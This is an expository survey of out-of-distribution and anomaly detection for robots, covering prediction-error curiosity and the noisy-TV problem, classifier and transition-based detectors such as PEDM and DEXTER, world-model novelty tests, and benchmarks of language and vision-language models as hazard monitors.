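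### Prediction error and the noisy television

The best-known failure of prediction error comes from research on curious agents, which earn rewards for reaching situations that their world models predict badly. Such an agent can stay indefinitely in front of a television showing random noise, because the next picture is always unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this "noisy television" problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991.

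The source of the noise can be ordinary. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) uses the example of moving leaves, whose exact pixels no model can predict and whose motion makes no difference to the agent. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) placed a television in a simulated maze and let the agent's actions change the channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. The study also notes that a weak model or a limited view causes the same problem even when nothing is truly random.

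A runtime monitor that uses prediction error has a similar problem. An advertising screen in the delivery robot's lobby would raise the score on every trip, and more training wouldn't lower it. If engineers raised the threshold to tolerate the screen, they could miss the smaller error when the robot's wheels start to slip on a wet floor.

The standard repair separates two sources of error. If the world model predicts ŝ, the agent then observes s′, and E[s′] is the average of the possible next observations, the expected squared error is

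E‖ŝ − s′‖² = ‖ŝ − E[s′]‖² + E‖s′ − E[s′]‖².

The first part, called reducible or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has yet to learn, and more data can shrink it. The second part is called irreducible or aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from randomness in the outcome itself.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the irreducible error at each place, which is the error that will remain once the world model has learned all it can. The agent's reward is the current error minus that estimate. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while in the other half each pixel is set by its own coin flip on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the error in that half can't stay below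 about √200 × 0.5, or 7.07.

After 35,000 steps, the agent that sought raw prediction error had spent nearly all its time among the coin flips. Its world model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The agent with the critic reached 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given the true noise level. The separation works well in this small world, but Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested it in more complex ones.

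Even perfectly separating reducible from irreducible error would not identify hazards, because reducible error can be harmless and irreducible error can be a warning. When the robot first passes a new sculpture, most of its prediction error is reducible, since a few more visits would teach the world model what the sculpture looks like, but the sculpture is no threat. When a small child plays beside the robot's path, much of the error is irreducible, because no amount of data determines where the child will step next. Subtracting that error would remove a good reason to slow down. A hazard can also produce no prediction error at all, as when the world model perfectly predicts that driving on will take the robot down a staircase.

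Another approach is to ignore changes that are irrelevant to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* divides the sources of change into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it, such as another vehicle, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as moving leaves. It measures prediction error on learned features that are meant to exclude the third group. This comes closer to measuring hazard because it depends on consequences for the agent. However, many things affect a robot harmlessly, and a robot can hurt a person without being affected itself.

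The filter can also fail to remove noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* describes how giving an agent a remote control for a noisy television defeats the filter, because the noise then depends on the agent's actions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes another trap, in which an agent that soon loses interest in a few randomly changing pictures could get stuck forever in front of a television that never stops showing new ones.

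Reducible uncertainty is also a flawed measure of novelty because it shrinks as more training data makes a model more certain of its parameters. With unlimited data, it vanishes from the model's predictions, even though unfamiliar things still exist. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that estimated its own reducible uncertainty. Its OOD detection became worse as they gave it more ordinary training data.

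### Classifier and feature scores

Robots often have a network that classifies what the camera shows, and many detectors reuse it. The simplest score is

1 − maxₖ p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. It rises when the classifier is unsure which label is right. Feature scores use the classifier's internal description of the image, z, and measure its distance from the nearest class seen in training:

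minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

where μₖ is the average description of class k. This is the Mahalanobis distance again, now with one centre for each class.

Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether an input is OOD. The first measures uncertainty about the label, which can be high even for a familiar image, since many ordinary photographs contain several objects and fit more than one label. In their tests, uncertainty-based scores separated such photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an image unlike any in its training data. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary images also accepted more than 60 per cent of OOD images on average.

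Feature scores fail when a classifier's training didn't require it to learn the relevant difference. A network that sorts images into aeroplanes, cats and trucks has little need for features that tell cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.54. Similarly, the delivery robot's network may have learned to tell floors from walls and people. It could well represent a glass door as a continuation of the corridor, because its training didn't require it to distinguish the glass.

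To find out what these detectors respond to, researchers have varied semantic and covariate shift separately. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of new objects in photographs that look like the training photographs. The familiar classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and the new ones came from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way. The researchers removed any class that overlapped with a familiar one, as "frozen dessert" does with "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the category system for them was inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the familiar ones and six more checking individual images, which left 31,807 photographs in 637 classes.

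In a test of nine detectors on 13 networks, the simple uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.798 for telling ordinary photographs from photographs of new objects. No newer detector beat it by more than 0.01, and three did much worse.

The researchers also compared the photographs of new objects with sketches of familiar ones. A detector of new objects should score the photographs higher, but all nine detectors had AUROCs below 0.5, from 0.26 to 0.46. The worst, which measures distance to the nearest training images, scored a sketch of a familiar object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new object about three times in four. The same comparison with paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects gave AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.48.

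A sketch is a drastic change, so Yang and colleagues also compared renditions and new objects that were about equally far from the training images, as measured by a separate network. Three modern detectors still responded more strongly to the renditions. The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still identified with 98 per cent confidence. Before the zoom, the three detectors rated the picture as more familiar than 99 per cent of the photographs of new objects. Afterwards, two of them rated it as more familiar than only about 61 per cent.

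They then ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks had no training, yet the detectors consistently rated blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ordinary. Some of the detectors' response evidently comes from image texture and network design rather than training.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached the partly different conclusion that shift should be measured in degrees. They compared the question of when an image becomes OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains can be removed from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. To measure shift, they used CLIP, a model that describes images and text with the same set of features. They trained a transformation on pairs of phrases that differed only in object or only in style, so that it split CLIP's features into a semantic half and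 a covariate half. They then sorted more than 11 million photographs into eight levels of each kind of shift, by distance from the training images.

Semantic shift had the largest effect on these photographs. Each extra level of semantic shift raised the AUROC of the simple uncertainty score by about 0.056, while each extra level of covariate shift lowered it by about 0.02. Most of the eight detectors followed this pattern. A robot could therefore miss a hazard, because an unfamiliar object is harder to detect when the image is also unusual, as it might be at night.

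Ordinary photographs contain few extreme changes of style, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, such as comic book and papercut. On these images, greater covariate shift raised the scores of several detectors. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, an extra level of style shift raised the AUROC by 0.029, slightly more than the 0.027 for an extra level of semantic shift.

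The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Long and colleagues mostly measured how easily detectors pick out images of new classes as those images change. Yang and colleagues compared how detectors respond to familiar objects in a strange style and new objects in a normal one. Together, the results suggest that detectors respond to new objects, but that a large enough change in appearance can produce an equal or stronger response. Neither benchmark measures danger, so in both, detecting a harmless sculpture would count as much as detecting a glass door across the robot's route.

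### Outlier training and multiple scores

A popular improvement is outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their tests of new objects but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A robot with such a classifier might detect the sculpture more often but recognise people less reliably in dim light, which would turn a harmless change into a dangerous one. Wang and colleagues found that the method performed poorly on large benchmarks, and they attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training and test outliers.

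Larger networks help, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best result that any feature score could achieve by training a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC on the new objects in *ImageNet-OOD* was below 0.95. Actual detectors did considerably worse. Adding a feature score to an uncertainty score helped with only some networks and datasets.

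*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites this critique and attributes part of the problem to using a single number. It proves that, for practically any score, different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores, so no test based on the score alone can tell them apart. The corridor example shows this on a small scale, since a brightness change of 0.05 and the obstacle both score 10.24.

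The paper proposes keeping many numbers instead of one. Its method adds different amounts of noise to an image, uses a generative model to remove the noise, and compares each result with its noisy version by pixels, structure, texture and other properties. A small network then learns from labelled examples to identify the kind of shift. With ImageNet as the familiar data and five kinds of OOD image, the network was right 62 per cent of the time. A similar network given the scores of ten standard detectors was right 34 per cent of the time, and none of those detectors alone exceeded 24 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the method barely beat the ten combined scores, at 71.3 per cent to 70.8.

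A robot could use such labels to choose its response, for example by cleaning its lens after one kind of shift and stopping after another. Its designers would first have to decide which kinds are dangerous for that robot, and they would need examples of each, but a new hazard may not fit any of those kinds.

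## Detecting changed physics

Friction, mass and wind affect how things move, so a single image may not show them. A parcel looks the same whether it weighs one kilogram or ten. The evidence is in a transition (s, a, s′), which records the agent's state, its action and the next state.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second. On a dry floor, its brakes slow it by 2.25 metres a second every second, so it stops in half a metre. On the wet floor, they slow it half as quickly, so it needs a whole metre. A tenth of a second after braking starts, the robot's world model predicts a speed of 1.275 metres a second, but the true speed is 1.3875. Before braking, the predicted and true speeds were almost the same, because rolling at a steady speed needs little grip. A detector that relies on transitions can't detect the wet floor until the robot does something that depends on friction,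 and by then it may be too late to stop.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

PEDM, short for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model", is a standard detector of this kind. Tom Haider and colleagues introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. Engineers record ordinary transitions and draw several random samples from the recording.
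2. They train a separate neural network on each sample. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state.
3. While the agent works, the monitor draws possible next states ŝ₁, ŝ₂, … from these distributions.
4. The monitor compares them with the observed next state s′ and uses the smallest error as its score, minᵢ ‖ŝᵢ − s′‖².

Taking the smallest error across several sampled predictions helps when an ordinary situation has more than one outcome. If an automatic door opens half the time, the average prediction is a half-open door, which is always wrong. Separate samples include open and closed doors, so either outcome gets a low score. This eases the noisy-television problem when outcomes are few, but no practical number of samples could cover every picture of random noise.

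Because PEDM scores transitions, it can miss unusual states whose dynamics are normal. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a pick-and-place test, PEDM was slightly better than a distance score at detecting a heavier box but worse at detecting a box in an unusual position.

### Disturbances that persist over time

A smudge on a robot's camera lens produces similar errors from frame to frame. Two-centimetre errors in the robot's estimate of its distance from a wall largely cancel out if their direction is random, but if they all point the same way for several seconds, the robot may steer into the wall.

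Nasvytis and colleagues tested whether detectors notice this difference. They began each episode with independent noise and then, at a random moment, switched to noise that depended on its own past:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ or Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, φ sets how strongly it persists and εₜ is a fresh random value. The overall size of the noise stayed the same.

In the simplest test, the true state never changed, so the agent observed only noise. A model trained on independent noise with an average of zero does best by always predicting zero, and its expected squared error is the variance of the noise. Persistent noise with the same variance produces the same average error, so PEDM did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50 for the two types of noise. In more realistic simulations, its average AUROC was only 0.59 when persistent noise affected the observations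 and 0.57 when it affected the state itself.

The researchers' alternative, DEXTER, analyses the last ten steps together. For each measurement, such as the angle of a joint, it calculates statistics that include the average, the number of peaks and how similar successive values are. It then uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data at random. Unusual values tend to be separated from the rest after few splits, so they get high scores. DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 in the simplest test, and was the best of four detectors in 28 of the 30 other tests.

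A version called DEXTER+C also accumulates small deviations over time. If Aₜ is the current score and Ā is its average on ordinary data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 1 per cent of ordinary episodes would trigger an alarm. Suppose ordinary scores average 0.50 and a fault raises them to 0.52. No single score stands out, but the total grows by 0.02 a step and passes a threshold of 0.4 on the 21st step.

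Looking at a longer stretch of time is less useful when a change is large and sudden. Nasvytis and colleagues also changed the mass in CartPole and, separately, added a force to it. The detection times below use the running total for both detectors, and 200 steps means that the detector missed the change:

| Change | PEDM: AUROC | DEXTER: AUROC | PEDM: steps to alarm | DEXTER: steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
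| Mass, minor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151 | 46 |
| Mass, severe | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3 | 51 |
| Added force, minor | 0.59 | 0.72 | 127 | 48 |
| Added force, severe | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 | 200 |

The researchers suggest combining the two methods. The slower one, DEXTER, may need only simpler statistics. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced its hundreds of statistics with two: the average of recent observations and the similarity of the latest one to the others. They report about 600 times less computation and accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong existing detectors.

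Some published detector scores are too high because prediction errors often grow during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a fault starts partway through, comparing later steps with earlier ones counts this ordinary growth as evidence that the detector works. To avoid this, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared each faulty step with the same step of a matching run without the fault in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In their earlier lunar-lander benchmark, this correction cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

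With the correction, PEDM averaged an AUROC of 0.917 across six simulations and DEXTER averaged 0.905. The best of the 15 detectors reached 0.958. It compared how well one model predicted each transition forwards with how well another predicted it backwards. A version with only the forward model did about as well, and the researchers recommend it. This version compares each prediction error with the usual error at that point in an episode and averages the result over 20 steps.

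Giving the best detector the agent's action as an input raised its AUROC by only 0.01. This small gain is weak evidence against the idea that actions help reveal changes in physics such as friction or mass, because the main comparison used only four faults: noisy, missing or shifted sensor readings, and a stuck actuator. The researchers left out faults that changed how far the agent moved at each step because they could not grade the severity of those faults consistently in every simulation.

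### A test without a hand-set threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold for each of these detectors. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that this requires some idea of how large future novelties will be. Their test instead derives a limit from the world model at every step.

They mainly used DreamerV2, a world model that condenses each image x into a short code z and keeps a summary h of what the agent has seen and done. It can estimate z from the history and the image together, from either one alone, or from neither. The test measures how far the full estimate is from each of the others using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

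KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z)),

which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. The monitor raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)],

where h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures surprise, or how much the new image changes what the model expected from the history. The right side measures how much better the model does with the image alone than with no information.

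Suppose that in an ordinary step the estimate from history alone is 1 unit away from the full estimate, the estimate from the image alone is 2 away, and the estimate from neither is 8 away. Since 1 is less than 8 − 2, the monitor raises no alarm. After the physics changes, the history becomes misleading and the image harder to interpret, so the first two distances might rise to 9 and 4. Since 9 is greater than 8 − 4, the monitor then raises an alarm.

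In unchanged environments, the test's false positive rate was at most 1 per cent. An earlier detector that also relied on prediction errors averaged 31 per cent in Atari games and 28 per cent in simulated robots. The researchers also measured how well surprise, the left side of the inequality, separated various novelties from ordinary play:

| Environment and change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Freeway: cars change colour | at least 0.99 |
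| Freeway: cars become invisible | at least 0.99 |
| Seaquest: the submarine's oxygen never runs out | at least 0.99 |
| Simulated walker: higher friction | at least 0.99 |
| Simulated humanoid: lower friction | 0.75 |
| Grid maze: a door disappears | 0.94 |
| Grid maze: lava appears | 0.73 |
| Simulated four-legged robot: changed damping | 0.51 |

Unlimited oxygen, which helps the player, had a higher score than lava, which kills the agent. Both triggered the alarm almost immediately. In Freeway, surprise was equally good at detecting a change of colour, which doesn't affect how the traffic moves, and invisible cars, which are much harder to avoid.

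The detector can also mistake an unfamiliar place for a changed world. In one experiment, the agent had learned to cross a maze from left to right and had rarely seen the back of a door. When it later saw the back, the detector raised an alarm although the door had not changed. The detector identified the real novelty, a disabled goal, with 49 per cent accuracy, which rose to 91 per cent after the researchers trained the agent from both sides.

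Removing the hand-set threshold also removes a way to account for how serious a mistake would be. The KL inequality is the same test whether the robot carries soup or paper towels, because neither side of it includes the consequences of a mistake.

### World models on real robots

Several teams have recently tested these ideas on real machines. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis et al., 2026) monitored a robotic crane using only external cameras. The system produces one score from errors in predicting the crane's movements and another from changes in the crane's estimated physical properties, such as motor strength. The researchers trained it in simulation with motors at 50 to 150 per cent of normal strength, so that it could learn how motor strength affects movement.

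The experiments included 80 normal runs, 40 in which something struck the load or cable, and 120 in which one of the three motors was deliberately slowed. The estimated properties mostly revealed mild motor faults, while prediction errors were better at revealing collisions and severe faults. AWARE used both and scored 0.77 on average precision, which rewards finding anomalies without raising false alarms. The next best method scored 0.61, and assigning scores at random gave 0.17. AWARE also identified the faulty motor 88 per cent of the time.

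Beddow and colleagues counted a motor running at 75 per cent of its normal speed as an anomaly whether or not it endangered anyone. They acknowledge that harmless new operating conditions, such as different terrain under a mobile robot, could cause false alarms.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, studied a two-armed robot that a technician operated remotely to plug in data-centre cables. They trained a world model only on successful runs and used its uncertainty about the next observation as a score. On average, the score correctly classified 95 per cent of failed runs and 88 per cent of successful ones, although the test had only nine failures and seven successes. The uncertainty rose shortly before the robot dropped a cable, which could give time to intervene. It also rose during abandoned attempts to grasp a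 cable, which were not failures.

Uncertainty worked better than prediction error, which caught 88 per cent of failures. The researchers suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by chance even when the situation is unfamiliar. PEDM may have the same problem, because only one of its samples has to be close to the outcome.

In a simulated task, Ward and colleagues recoloured the block a robot had to push and, separately, reduced the block's friction. Both changes generally raised the uncertainty score, and the researchers treated both as failure conditions. They acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, could cause false alarms.

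Other sensors can provide evidence that cameras miss. *MAIA* (2026) uses images, planned actions, and force and torque measurements to predict how physical contact will develop. If a light parcel and a heavy one look the same, a force sensor can register the difference as soon as the robot starts to lift.

### Surprise at impossible events

World models for robots usually learn from one machine's experience, whereas V-JEPA learned from varied natural videos. It predicts the learned features of a video's masked parts instead of their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tests it with a method that psychologists use on infants. The model receives two nearly identical videos, one of which is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the model has learned that objects still exist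 when hidden, its prediction error should be higher for the impossible video.

The study found that V-JEPA's prediction errors could be used to distinguish possible from impossible events without training on the tests. A model can therefore learn some basic physical rules from video, though properties such as mass and friction may be harder to learn this way. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that video alone may not be enough.

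A physically impossible observation is good evidence that something is wrong with a robot's perception. If a pedestrian seems to vanish in the middle of an open lobby, the robot's software has probably lost track of someone who is still there, so the robot has reason to slow down.

Most accidents, however, obey the laws of physics. If a robot slides on a wet floor, a model trained on many videos of skidding cars might give the slide a low surprise score. A magician who makes a ball disappear in the lobby could produce a high score without putting anyone at risk. The test also compares two matched videos, while a working robot receives only one stream of images and needs a score threshold.

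### From changed physics to harm

Transition-based detectors can help a robot tell a change in appearance from a change in dynamics. If an image detector gives the dim corridor a high score but the robot's position and speed still match its predictions, the change is probably only visual. If the image looks normal but the robot moves unexpectedly, the physics has probably changed. This works best when the world model predicts physical quantities. The scores in the Freeway and block-pushing tests came from models that predicted images or image features, so they rose for both kinds of change. Faulty sensors can also make normal movement look wrong, which could be mistaken for changed physics.

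Even a perfect detector of changed physics would not show whether the change was harmful. Suppose the delivery robot has better tyres, so that on a dry floor it slows by 3.375 metres a second every second. After a tenth of a second of braking, its speed is 1.1625 metres a second, which is 0.1125 below the prediction. On the wet floor with the old tyres, it was 0.1125 above. The squared errors are identical, but the robot stops in a third of a metre with the better tyres and needs a metre on the wet floor. Similarly, the CartPole agent coped with large changes in gravity but not with a sideways force.

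One partial remedy is to count only errors in variables that matter for safety:

(s′ − ŝ)ᵀ W (s′ − ŝ),

where W is a table of weights. An engineer could give a high weight to the robot's speed and its distance from people, and no weight to the picture on an advertising screen. This would reduce false alarms, but the robot could still miss a hazard that acts through a variable with no weight, such as its tilt when it carries soup. The weighted error also remains the same for better tyres and a wet floor.

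A value function can distinguish those two cases. It estimates V(s), the total future reward that the agent can expect from state s, so the difference

V(ŝ) − V(s′)

is positive when the outcome is worse than predicted and negative when it is better. If a collision carries a large penalty, slower braking towards an obstacle would raise this score and faster braking would lower it. Haider and colleagues discuss comparing situations by their expected future reward, but note that robots usually receive no reward signal once they are at work. A value function learned during training avoids the need for one.

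That value function also assumes the old physics. Suppose a person is standing 0.8 metres ahead when the robot begins to brake on the wet floor. After a tenth of a second, the robot has travelled about 0.14 metres and is moving at 1.3875 metres a second. With normal braking from then on, it would stop after a total of 0.57 metres, so the value function still rates the situation as safe. But the robot needs a metre to stop on the wet floor, so it hits the person. The error recurs at every step, so a running total of it would eventually reveal the problem, but perhaps not in time.

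Waiting for rewards or costs to change is even slower. If wind pushes a drone off course, the cost may rise only after the drone is in danger. Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected this approach partly because it could raise the alarm too late for the agent to recover.

A better option is to estimate the new physics and then recalculate what will happen. If the robot knew that its braking had halved, it could work out that it needed a metre to stop and compare this with the distance to the person. AWARE's estimates of motor strength are a step towards this, but they were off by an average of 18 percentage points with camera data. They also took about four seconds to settle after a fault began, in which time the delivery robot would travel about six metres. The estimates were less accurate for severe faults outside the training range, where the danger may be greatest.

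Engineers can also train a detector to recognise predictions that tend to precede failure. *Foresight* (2026) trains a detector on a world model's internal predictions, using recordings labelled only as successes or failures, and reports effective failure detection in simulations and on real robots. *FARM* (2026) also looks for signs of failure in a world model's internal predictions. The labels provide information about harm that prediction error lacks, but they cover only failures that have already happened. A change in physics can also undermine *Foresight*'s control of false alarms, which the paper says depends on deployment conditions matching those used to set the detector's threshold.

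*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a four-legged inspection robot whose monitor has three categories: success, known failure and anomaly. The robot can respond differently to each, but a slippery floor and a new set of tyres could both be classed as anomalies.

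## Language models as judges of hazard

A person can usually tell that a slippery floor calls for more caution than new tyres by working out what the unfamiliar thing is and what it could lead to. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text, can often make similar judgements about situations a robot has never met. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images as well as text. Researchers have tried both as runtime monitors, with mixed results.

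### Familiar things in misleading combinations

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two failures of Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car before Autopilot disengaged. In the other, pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards made cars brake unnecessarily.

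These failures are hard to blame on any single component, because the objects on the truck really are traffic lights and the billboard really does show a stop sign. Elhafsi and colleagues call such cases semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of familiar things that can mislead an agent. Surprise scores are poorly suited to them, because trucks, traffic lights, billboards and stop signs are all common in driving data. BDD100K, a widely used set of driving images, doesn't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore.

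### A monitor from 2023

To detect such cases, the researchers built a monitor that turns each image into text and asks an LLM about it:

1. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT compares the camera image with a long list of phrases. Each phrase pairs an object with a place, such as "near the road", and the detector returns the phrases that match.
2. A program inserts these phrases into a prompt. The prompt explains that the task is to find anything that could make a camera-based autonomous vehicle act unsafely, act unpredictably or break traffic rules.
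3. The LLM answers four questions about each object: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvre.
4. The LLM labels each object as normal or anomalous, and then labels the whole scene.

The prompt includes a worked example with a cyclist on the pavement, a car on the road and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. The cyclist and the car are normal, but the balloon is an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake it for a green traffic light, even though it is a reasonable thing to carry. The verdict therefore depends on what an object could make the vehicle do, which is much closer to hazard than a surprise score is. The LLM, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, accepted only text, so all its information about the scene came from the object detector.

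Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator with five types of scenario. The strange object was an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train in the next lane.

| Scenario | Cases | Anomalies detected | Ordinary observations that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 10 | – | 9% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | 10 | – | 46% |
| Stop signs on billboards or posters | 16 | 94% | 14% |
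| Traffic lights on trucks | 18 | 84% | 20% |
| Strange objects | 15 | 100% | 7% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 22% |

The researchers compared the LLM with two surprise scores. SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the vehicle's object detector is, found 30 per cent of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of ordinary observations. The Mahalanobis distance found 48 per cent, with false alarms on 21 per cent. The LLM detected far more anomalies than either, but its false-alarm rate of 22 per cent means about 26 false alarms a minute at two observations a second.

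The scoring was also generous. The researchers counted an anomaly as detected if a method raised even one alarm while it was in view, but they counted false alarms observation by observation. In the episodes with anomalies, the LLM's false-alarm rate was 12 per cent. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would have a 72 per cent chance of raising at least one over ten independent observations. The generous scoring can't explain the LLM's lead, though, because the researchers scored all three methods the same way, and the Mahalanobis distance raised three times as many false alarms in those episodes but detected about half as many anomalies.

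The surprise scores were better, however, at catching mistakes the vehicle's object detector made in ordinary scenes. SCOD caught 80 per cent of these errors and the LLM caught 9 per cent, with similar false-alarm rates of 46 and 42 per cent. The LLM had no access to the detector's uncertainty, so it could not tell a correct report of a stop sign from a mistaken one.

### Failures that the language model did not foresee

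In the second experiment, a robot arm controlled by a learned policy called CLIPort had to put coloured blocks into coloured bowls. In 250 simulated episodes, the researchers added an object that looked like a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. In another 250, they added an object that looked like neither. They gave the LLM a text description of the scene and asked whether the extra object could confuse the robot.

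The LLM's judgements mostly matched human intuition. It flagged 86 per cent of the look-alikes and 16 per cent of the neutral objects, while an autoencoder's reconstruction error flagged 51 and 24 per cent. Some of the mismatches with people's judgements came from wording. For example, a light brown hat and an orange bowl beside it looked similar, but the LLM did not flag the hat because light brown and orange are different colours.

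The LLM's alarms gave almost no information about whether the policy would actually fail. Across all 500 episodes, the policy failed in 51 per cent of those with an alarm and 49 per cent of those without one. With a look-alike on the table, the LLM raised an alarm in 113 of the 136 episodes in which the policy failed, but also in 103 of the 114 in which it succeeded. With a neutral object, it raised an alarm in 17 of 114 failures and 22 of 136 successes.

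There are two likely reasons. First, the prompt asked the LLM to flag any similarity "just in case", which encouraged false alarms. Second, an LLM can judge which objects would confuse a competent robot, but CLIPort's failures often had nothing to do with confusing objects. The policy failed about 30 per cent of the time even without an extra object, and some of its failures, such as reaching repeatedly for empty parts of the table, could not be predicted from a description of the scene.

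### Later tests on vehicles and robots

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on 12 real scenes of kinds that had caused problems for automated vehicles. The scenes included a truck with traffic lights on board, a traffic officer giving hand signals, and a panel across a road with a realistic picture of the road continuing. Four LLMs received a list of detected objects and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

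The models' confidence that a scene contained an anomaly varied widely. For a car with a lifelike advertisement of cyclists on its rear window and boot, Llama 3.1 8B gave a confidence of 90 per cent, while the other three models gave between 5 and 10 per cent. For the truck with traffic lights, confidence ranged from 18 to 85 per cent. Llama had the highest or joint-highest confidence in seven of the 12 scenes, although it was one of the smaller models.

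Loukas and colleagues tested no ordinary scenes, so these results don't show that the models can separate hazards from harmless scenes. A model that called everything an anomaly would have scored perfectly. The object detector's list of phrases also included a description of each of the 12 anomalies, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". A vehicle on the road would need to recognise hazards that nobody had described in advance.

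Timing was the focus of Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, a test with 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous. The videos came from a physics simulator and a video generator. An earlier benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) also had a video component, but Pu and colleagues wanted one about a robot's own actions. They marked when each robot visibly began to move towards danger, when harm became unavoidable and when it occurred. The best time for an alarm runs from the first of these moments until 200 milliseconds before the second. These are the results for four of the 16 models they tested, as shares of all videos:

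| Model | Alarm too early | Alarm in the best window | Hazard missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 55% |

In the remaining videos, the alarm came late. An alarm before the robot does anything dangerous is probably a reaction to something else in the scene, such as a knife on a counter. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely missed a hazard, but two-thirds of its verdicts came before there was anything to detect. Every video contained a hazard, so the test does not directly measure how often the models would raise alarms about a robot working safely.

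Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, took 34,912 frames from recordings of real robots moving among people and obstacles, and labelled each one safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mostly by distance. In one set of recordings, a frame was unsafe if the robot touched something or a person was within 0.6 metres. They then asked three VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters each to classify the frames. The models received two to 32 recent images, sometimes with the robot's motion and laser distance readings.

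None of the 96 combinations of model and input detected more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames. The best overall accuracy was 73.4 per cent, but answering "safe" every time would have scored 71.6 per cent.

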